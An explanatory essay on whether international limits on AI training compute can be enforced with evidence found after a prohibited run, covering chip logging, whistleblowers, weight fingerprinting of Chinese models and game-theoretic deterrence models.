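# Whether AI agreements can rest on after-the-fact evidence of prohibited training

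## Training limits, and when a breach can be seen

Under an international limit on AI training, states would agree not to train AI models using more than a set amount of computation. Researchers have proposed such agreements, but no states have publicly signed one. Much of the technical work behind the proposals concerns detecting prohibited training while it is under way. If that fails, the first proof of a breach may appear only when the model is finished or in use, and the other parties can then rely only on the obligations that still apply.

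Suppose such an agreement limits training to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations per model. In early January, one state starts a training run twice that size in an undeclared data centre. The run ends in late April. Engineers test the model in May and June, and the state's ministries and military laboratories use it from July. In late December, an engineer from the project takes internal documents to a foreign embassy. The other parties learn of the breach eight months after the run ended, too late to stop it. What they can still demand depends on what else the state promised, for example never to use a model trained in breach of the limit, or to keep records and open them to the other parties. It also matters whether the prospect of those demands would have given the state any reason to hold back in January.

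### What the limit counts

An AI model is a large set of numbers in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which a computer exposes the model to a large amount of data and the numbers change as the model learns from it. These numbers are the model's *weights* (also called parameters), and a *training run* is the computation that produces them. After the run, the weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running a finished model to get outputs is called *inference*, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

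The usual measure of a training run is its total number of operations, in *FLOP* (floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training uses). A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The run in the example above, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would therefore take 100,000 such chips between ten and eleven weeks at full speed, or about sixteen weeks if they averaged two thirds of it. Since chips differ, analysts often compare facilities in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. On Nvidia's published peak speeds, an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the hidden data centre holds roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents.

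A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. Governments have used thresholds to trigger duties but never to forbid a run. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

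FLOP is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists or count its users before it has any. Heim and Koessler add that more computation tends to go with more capability, and that outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. (This last advantage shrinks when the state owns the data centre and the outsider is a rival government.) They also call the measure a crude proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and in general would not let it alone determine what a developer must do.

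A flat ban on training above some number of FLOP goes further than that. The best argument for it is probably that rivals can agree on a number and roughly estimate each other's compliance, while they might argue for years about whether a particular model is dangerous.

A compute limit still leaves room for dispute over which training counts. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers improve a model with smaller rounds of training and other techniques. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, one of the main techniques, usually takes about 1% of the compute of pre-training, though it took 14% in one of the largest cases they knew of. They would leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring each time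 is impractical. A recital of the EU AI Act suggests counting everything up to deployment. A treaty drafter would need to recheck Heim and Koessler's 2024 compute figures, because a state could otherwise stop pre-training just short of the limit, improve its model a great deal afterwards, and claim it had complied.

### Where along a run a breach shows

A prohibited model passes through several stages, and different rules apply at each.

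| Stage | Rules that could apply | Where others could first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Export controls, chip tracking, declarations of facilities, ceilings on data-centre size | Customs and financial records, satellite images, inspections of chip factories |
| Training | The compute threshold, licences for large runs, monitoring of data centres | Power use, inspectors on site, automatic reports from chips |
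| Testing | Duties to evaluate the model and share the results | Interviews with staff, audits of documents, whistleblowers |
| Internal use | Bans on any use of a prohibited model, duties to report use | Whistleblowers, espionage |
| Release | Bans on deployment | Anyone with access to the model |
| Harm | Liability, sanctions | Victims and investigators |

Most of the methods in the upper rows come from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. These are separate violations. A stock of chips does not breach a limit on training, since the same hardware can be used for inference, so at the first stage outsiders learn only that a state has capacity. If the agreement also caps data centres or requires a *declaration* of them (a formal statement of a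 party's chips, facilities or training runs), an undeclared data centre is itself a breach.

The signs at that stage are physical, such as data centre heat that infrared satellites can detect, or a region importing far more chips than its declared facilities need. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state can hide these signs by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, buying through shell companies, or using older or locally made chips. The data centres and chips it manages to keep from inspectors are its *hidden capacity*.

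When the breach begins depends on how the parties wrote the rule. If the agreement only forbids exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, the state in the example breaks it at about the end of February, when the running total passes the limit. An inspector on site in January would see a lawful run. If the agreement requires a licence before any large run starts, the breach begins on the first day, and observers have twice as long to catch it during the run.

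Wasil and colleagues think investigators could use a data centre's energy supply to estimate roughly how many FLOP it performs, though perhaps only well enough to expose large violations. To tell what a known data centre is computing, inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, is more confident. It argues that unapproved runs would be extremely hard to carry out unnoticed if inspectors worked alongside laboratory and data-centre staff and were free to question employees and examine hardware. That seems right for places where inspectors work, but the data centre in the example is not on their list.

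A breach becomes harder to see between the end of training and the model's release. Testing and *internal deployment* (use of a model inside the organisation or state that made it, without release) may look like any other computing from outside, and the people who know about it are mostly staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees, because a determined state might stop them from contacting inspectors on their own. The state can also keep the project small. A breach is easiest to notice once outsiders can see the model, but a government that wanted it for military or research purposes has little reason to release it.

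The end of the run divides these stages into two groups. *Ex ante controls*, such as licensing, chip tracking and monitored data centres, act before or during the run. *Ex post evidence* is evidence of a prohibited run that becomes available only after the run is complete. Evidence becomes available when the other parties can see it, so power records from February are ex post evidence if no other party obtains them until December, after the run is complete.

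Evidence found after a training run has ended can still come in time. Wasil and colleagues want "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Discovery one week after the end of the run might still meet that test, since the weights would hardly have been of use to anyone by then. Whether discovery after eight months would meet it depends on the *response window*, the time in which the other parties can still respond effectively.

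### Why chip evidence may weaken

Late discovery would be a minor problem if every dangerous model needed an enormous data centre. It becomes a serious one because, as Heim and Koessler note, training methods improve and reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year. A fixed compute threshold therefore gradually becomes a poorer guide to risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years a state could match the model in the example with an eighth of the compute, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a quarter of the limit and therefore legal. It could do so in the same sixteen weeks with about 4,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000, or with fewer over a longer period. The parties could lower the limit to keep up, and Heim and Koessler name efficiency gains as a reason to lower thresholds. But a lower limit forbids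 smaller runs, which need fewer chips and less power, and outside detection fails below a certain size of facility, so the parties may still miss dangerous models.

Heim and Koessler think that the link between compute and risk may loosen gradually. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which suggests that frontier developers were still benefiting from scale, and two more years of such growth would bring the largest runs to somewhat above 10²⁶. But this growth is reassuring only while it continues. An agreement that worked would stop training runs from growing while methods kept improving, unless it also restricted research on methods, and research leaves much less for an inspector to find than a data centre does.

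### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Proposals for AI verification borrow heavily from work on nuclear weapons. In their newsletter essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked on nuclear weapons issues, complain that AI writers often conflate two practices that have little in common.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies nuclear safeguards inside states. Its inspectors check that a civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian, and their core purpose is to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of material that could be used in weapons. A state is noncompliant if it refuses safeguards or if inspectors catch it violating them.

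In arms-control verification, the states in a treaty watch each other and judge whether what they observe fits the restrictions they accepted. Deploying a forbidden weapon would be noncompliance. Panda and McKeon stress that verification has no general form. Verification of the INF Treaty, the US–Soviet agreement on intermediate-range missiles, was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely at a distance.

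The distinction changes what the engineer's documents would have to prove in December. Under IAEA-style rules, the undeclared data centre is itself the violation. The documents establish it even if they leave the size of the run in doubt, and an agency with its own inspectors makes the finding. Under an arms-control-style limit, rival governments have to convince themselves, and anyone whose support they want, that the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement could contain both kinds of rule, which would make late evidence more useful.

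Neither pattern removes the political difficulty. Panda and McKeon write that technology has limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI. They also observe that governments are less able to ignore worst cases when the stakes are higher. A government that learns in December that a model has been in use since July will probably assume the worst about what the model has done.

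### What exists officially, as of December 2026

No arrangement that the United States announced with China or with its own AI companies between September and early December 2026 is known to set a binding limit on training. After a summit in September, the White House said that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), with the next meeting due by November, and would open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave the dialogue's aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to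 serious incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

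The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports one substantive point from Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This point concerns the use of AI, not its training. The article also mentions new US restrictions of 16 November on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Those are ex ante controls, but the US imposes them on China without China's agreement.

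The other arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is domestic. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is not a law and does not appoint a common government auditor or set a single testing method. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, when they also aim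 to have had a board committee review compliance. The auditor would check whether a company's safety controls work, but nothing in the published terms requires it to count FLOP or report to a foreign government.

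## What evidence a finished training run leaves

In the example, the other parties learn of the run from an engineer's documents. They might also recover chip logs, the data centre's electricity and purchase records, or a copy of the model. The most precise evidence exists only if the parties installed equipment to collect it before the run began.

### Records made during the run

Once a chip moves on from a training run to other work, its memory holds nothing from that run. Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, proposes a way for chips to keep a record that inspectors could check afterwards.

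A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would interrupt the work at random moments and copy this portion to long-term storage. It would also compute a *hash* of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce. The hash would stay on the chip or go to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each copy.

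Inspectors can't learn anything about the run from a hash alone, so the developer must also keep a *training transcript*: the training data in the order the model saw it, the run's settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When inspectors pick a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that led to the weights recorded on it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring copies, redo the training between them and check that the result is close to the later copy. It won't match exactly, because hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge. They would do this in a small, disconnected data centre that both sides trust, so that the developer's data and weights stay secret. If the transcript passes these checks, the inspectors can use it to calculate the run's FLOP.

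Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose the state in the example had used declared chips, 32,000 out of a national stock of one million. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate Shavit assumes, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in any 30 days. By late April all 32,000 chips had been working past the limit for about eight weeks. The core of Shavit's sampling formula gives the number of chips that inspectors must draw at random:

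n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qr)

Inspectors need to check 75 chips to have a 90% chance of catching a run that used 3.2% of the chips, if each chip used had a 95% chance of saving a snapshot. Snapshots from before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit promises detection only of runs at least twice the limit. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

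But the state in the example used an undeclared data centre, so a sample of declared chips would include none used in the training. Shavit's scheme therefore needs a directory of every chip and its owner, starting at the factory. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features that the scheme requires, and governments may not be able to find them all.

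Transcripts are the other weak point, because a developer might report one long run as several short ones or construct a false transcript that ends in the right weights. Shavit suggests making the developer commit to its data and settings at the start, by having the chip log a hash of them before anyone knows which weights a snapshot will capture. It is unclear whether this works for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Researchers had already broken earlier methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work.

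A cruder check is whether a data centre did more computing than its owner has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, includes this check in a larger plan with six layers of verification, each meant to be able to detect a violation without the others. Three layers use hardware: security features inside the AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and other physical signs. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

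The sensors would allow *compute accounting*. In the simplest version, meters record how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors compare the total with the hours the declared work should have taken if run efficiently. Any large excess needs explaining. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from power draw, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared jobs. All three methods are imprecise, because a chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed it achieves, varies from below 1% to around 90%.

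A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours in a year. The run in the example took about 86 million, so an accounting accurate only to within 10% could miss all of it. Baker and colleagues therefore think such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the trusted computing infrastructure needed to re-run declared work "a tall order".

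The monitoring hardware has to be in place before the training run starts. Inspectors who arrive afterwards at a data centre with ordinary firmware and no meters will find no snapshots saved by the chips and no tally of chip-hours. The developer may have kept data and intermediate weights for purposes such as debugging, but nothing on the chips would show that this record was complete. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion if their features were not secure enough, although the parties could add outside sensors to existing chips instead. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until the technology improves substantially.

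Records can become more useful with age, if they are authentic. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could securely store a developer's code and data and re-examine them once methods for detecting fakes have improved. A state that deceived inspectors would then risk being caught by better tests for years afterward.

### People who worked on it

An engineer can report a training run without special hardware, and large runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a secret project, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff.

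Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require relevant staff to make regular visits to an office secured by the inspectors, so that inspectors can hear from employees whom the state would otherwise silence. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not expose a whistleblower. During the visit, employees could read their employer's declarations about their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise, and point out anything false. An engineer who has never heard of a secret run might still know that a declared project did not use the chips the declaration assigns to it.

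Whistleblowers with family in the country also need protection after they report. Baker and colleagues mention asylum and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps bring in, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A treaty body would probably need its own fund, since a state in breach might never pay a fine. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that investigators can independently confirm.

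A whistleblower's job affects what they can prove. A manager may know who ordered the run but not its size, while an engineer may have logs that let others calculate it. Documents help, although the accused state will say that its accuser forged them. Interviews can expose lies when staff contradict one another, if they haven't agreed on a convincing story. Intelligence agencies can work without the state's cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations. But they tend to guard their sources, so other governments must decide whether to trust the agencies.

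Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and note their strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because a state can pick a small, loyal team, watch it closely and tell each member little. The team can get even smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering. I find that worry persuasive for a military project, but less so for a company that hires on the open market.

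### Bills, purchases and buildings

Even without a treaty, building and running a data centre produces paperwork such as electricity bills, invoices for chips and cooling equipment, and construction contracts. These records can serve as evidence after a training run only if someone has kept them and the other parties have a right to see them.

They can show that a facility existed and how much computing it could have done. In the example, 32,000 H100-equivalents running for sixteen weeks could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 50% utilisation that Baker and colleagues call common in training, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶, well over the limit. But the state could claim that its chips ran at less than a third of their top speed, or spent half their time on inference, and either would bring the training total to or below the limit. Electricity bills will rarely be enough to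 disprove such a claim.

The state can also forge these records. Baker and colleagues class financial audits and suppliers' records as supplementary evidence, because a determined state could get around them. But hiding a facility creates new witnesses. For example, only a few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and their employees could report the order.

### The model

A model's abilities are weak evidence of how much computing its training took. The developer may have used better algorithms, or may have trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities with less computing. An accuser who has only seen the model perform well cannot rule out either explanation.

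A copy of the weights is more useful. Investigators can estimate a run's FLOP as roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, but they usually depend on the developer for the token count. With 500 billion active parameters, a run on 30 trillion tokens stays just below 10²⁶ FLOP, while one on 40 trillion exceeds it. The weights may also retain traces of the random numbers from which training started, which depend on the type of chip that generated them. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an Unemployment Labs report of 12 November 2026, used those traces to identify chips. The method requires a copy of the weights but no equipment installed in advance.

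### Was there a run, was it too large, and who did it?

Good evidence on one of these questions can leave the others open. Chip logs and a genuine training transcript together would establish how large the run was, but an engineer's testimony may be the best evidence of who ordered it. Construction records may show little more than that a data centre exists.

The agreement has to say how sure the parties must be. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept. If the evidence falls short, they suggest escalating steps: asking for an explanation, investigating the suspect facility, demanding more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, requiring the state to switch off its AI data centres during the inquiry. They also list partial penalties, to discourage a state from hiding a large breach among several ambiguous ones.

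An agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that the accuser has to prove only that the state withheld a transcript or turned inspectors away. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusal is itself a sign of guilt. This seems the most practical answer to the difficulty of measuring a run's FLOP count months later, but it works only if the state had accepted a duty to cooperate.

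Responsibility is harder to establish when a government says that a company acted alone. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations, because they should notice a violation on their own territory or chips before foreign inspectors do. If a government or provider reports the company, the company is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, it looks complicit. But a government that failed to notice the violation would look just as complicit, so the rule is better for assigning liability than for finding out what happened.

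### The claims about Chinese developers

Nobody has yet had to prove a breach of a training limit, but accusations about how Chinese companies trained their models raise similar problems of proof. In late 2025 the news site The Information alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training its next model on 2,000 to 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), smugglers had supposedly shipped the chips to China in disguise from sham data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate the claim. DeepSeek denied it and said it was using Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

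In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official repeated the accusation to Reuters, adding that the Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, as Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports, so anyone outside the US government had to take the official's word for it. DeepSeek did not respond, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances.

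The November report offered evidence that others can check. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, analysed the published weights of models from several Chinese companies. It searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and chip layout for those that reproduced the traces. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older Nvidia generation.

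With so many combinations, some will match by accident. The group calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation), while its strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For two of the Chinese models, the researchers reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

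This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips generated the starting numbers, and it supports but does not prove the conclusion that they also did the training. If the V4 models DeepSeek released in April are the ones it was describing in 2025, the result casts doubt on its denial. The report does not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* was less cautious and reported that the companies had trained their models on the chips.

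The evidence about the run's size is much less precise. The group's best estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, within a range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. At Nvidia's published 16-bit speed and the group's assumed 35% utilisation, the full range corresponds to roughly 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would probably have been legal under the example's limit of 10²⁶. Under a limit of 10²⁵, the weights alone could not show whether it was legal.

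The new US chip restrictions of 16 November came four days after the report, but the timing does not show that the report prompted them. Financial Express links lawmakers' calls for tougher limits to a separate controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The official who spoke to Reuters also said that DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distillation from American models, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar allegations. The best evidence of distillation is probably the American companies' own records of who queried their models and how often, which outsiders cannot easily check. Proof of distillation would also weaken any argument that DeepSeek must have carried out a very large run, because distillation could also explain the model's abilities.

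## How likely detection must be, and how soon

The engineer in the example reaches the embassy almost twelve months after the run began. Would the prospect of such a discovery have deterred the state's leaders in January? The economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* models a would-be offender as weighing the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. A small chance of a heavy penalty can therefore deter as well as a large chance of a light one.

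### The smallest chance that deters

To apply this to a training limit, put a number on each outcome as the state's leaders see it. C is the value of complying while the other parties comply too. T is the value of a breakout that nobody answers in time. R is the value of a breakout that the others discover in time to answer. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a breakout is worth on average

qR + (1 − q)T

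and complying pays at least as well if

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what the state gains from a breakout that isn't discovered in time, and the denominator is how much timely discovery would reduce its payoff. If C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1.0, the numerator is 0.7 and the denominator is 2.2, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter the state.

Discovery counts here only if it comes before the response window closes. After that, the state still gets T, even if the engineer's documents prove the breach beyond doubt. The required chance of discovery also depends heavily on how the others respond to a timely finding. It is 58% if their response is so mild that R is 2.0, but only 22% if the response is harsh enough to bring R down to zero. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

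The relevant chance is the one on the route where the state is hardest to catch. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheater needs to get past only one part of a verification system and will pick the weakest, so the whole system detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. Shavit's sampling might catch a run on declared chips with 90% probability. If inspectors have only a 15% chance of finding an undeclared data centre in time, then 15% is the figure to compare with the 32% threshold. (This ignores the extra cost of the hidden route, and the option of spreading many small violations over several routes.)

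Mathematicians have studied the same problem as an *inspection game*. In a simple version, an inspector decides whether to pay for an inspection, which always exposes cheating, and a state decides whether to cheat. If the inspector always inspected, the state would never cheat and the inspections would seem a waste of money, but if the inspector then stopped, the state would gain by cheating. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. With the values above, the inspector inspects 32% of the time, and the state cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. A harsher penalty then leads to fewer inspections and the same amount of cheating.

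A public commitment by the inspector changes this, as Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir explain in a 2002 survey of these games. If the inspector is bound to inspect slightly more than 32% of the time, compliance becomes the state's best choice. An agreement that fixes the amount of monitoring in advance would work this way. If the parties cut the inspection budget after a few quiet years, the inspector and the state would again have to guess what the other will do.

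### How much monitoring that takes

The 32% figure comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), in which the economist Li Gan models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development while they continue safety research. One of them, the follower, is six months behind the other. The limit in the report's example would instead let both countries keep training below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the temptation to cheat is similar.

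Gan builds the values from a few assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, and a contested race gives each country half of that control. A catastrophe, which wipes out all of this, has a probability of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The three values follow:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
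- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

R is the value of an open race because the other country responds to a timely finding by restarting its own programme. If it kept waiting while its rival advanced, it would get 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Restarting gives it 1.0, so its threat to restart is credible.

Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is

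1 − e^(−mw)

Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

The logarithm is 0.383. Gan calculates that a follower breaking out at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, and uses this as the leader's response window. Deterrence then requires m to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

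That rate is so low that a breakout attempted anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The follower complies only because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out to 2.5, which it can get for certain by complying. If the payoffs are right, Gan's condition removes a rival's incentive to cheat, but it gives little protection against one that cheats regardless.

A government might want that protection as well. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 5% requires m = ln(1/0.05)/12, or about 0.25. That is one finding every four months, which takes almost eight times as much monitoring.

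Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit of m for each country. Neither will pay more than it gains from having an agreement, which is C − R, or 1.5, so m can be at most about 0.056. Even at that level, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. The 5% standard would cost each country 6.7, so both would accept it only if monitoring cost less than a quarter as much.

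### Why the window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of capacity, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower breaks out later in the pause, it starts from the same capability but with more chips, so it catches up sooner. The table gives Gan's windows and costs, with the 5% standard calculated from the same formula.

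| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Cost to each country (worth paying up to 1.5) | Findings a month needed to hold success to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.52 |

The cost of deterrence reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though the follower is still as far behind as on the first day. The pause that prompted Gan's paper, in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, lasts five years.

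Gan's window opens when the secret advance begins, so the sixteen-week run in the example uses up about 3.7 months of it. If the state started the run at the beginning of the pause, the engineer's visit to the embassy in late December would fall in the last days of a 12-month window. If the run started at month 24 of the pause, the window would close in late June, just before the ministries began to use the model.

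Suppose monitors have only ex post evidence, so they can find nothing until the run is over. At the start of the pause, about 8.3 months of the window would remain after the run, and deterrence would need 0.046 findings a month, which is still below the ceiling. By about month 5 of the pause, fewer than 6.89 months would remain, and the burden of deterrence would outweigh the agreement's value. This calculation is rough because it applies a model of continuous progress to a single run. But it suggests that an agreement relying only on ex post evidence would fail more than a year earlier than one whose monitors could also catch the run in progress.

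### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The values are assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control, and that the dates depend on the inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
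| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never pays |
| Strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4 | About 11 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

All but one of these results are Gan's. The exception, the figure for more valuable control, comes from applying the same formulas and interpolating between the windows given above. When control is more valuable, the chance of timely discovery has to rise from 32% to 50%, because a successful breakout brings a larger gain. At half the monitoring cost, the model stops at month 31.8, because after that the 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

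Close rivals have the hardest time reaching an agreement. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower takes a long time to finish catching up. A follower with as much compute as the leader does not depend on diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. At half that cost, the countries could start one.

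The danger of racing affects both whether the threat to restart is credible and how valuable an agreement is. Gan's separate simulation of AI development, based on AI Futures Project figures, puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race and 2.3% if they pause for 36 months. With these risks in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race it probably won't survive. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart the race doesn't deter it until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but the agreement has so little value that cooperation stops being worthwhile almost at once.

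*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related danger. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, each country keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, both could immediately use those chips for forbidden training, and the race might be faster and more dangerous than if they had never paused. The paper adds that the prospect of such a race could make the agreement more stable. In the formula, a worse race lowers R and so lowers the threshold for deterrence, as long as the other country would still respond.

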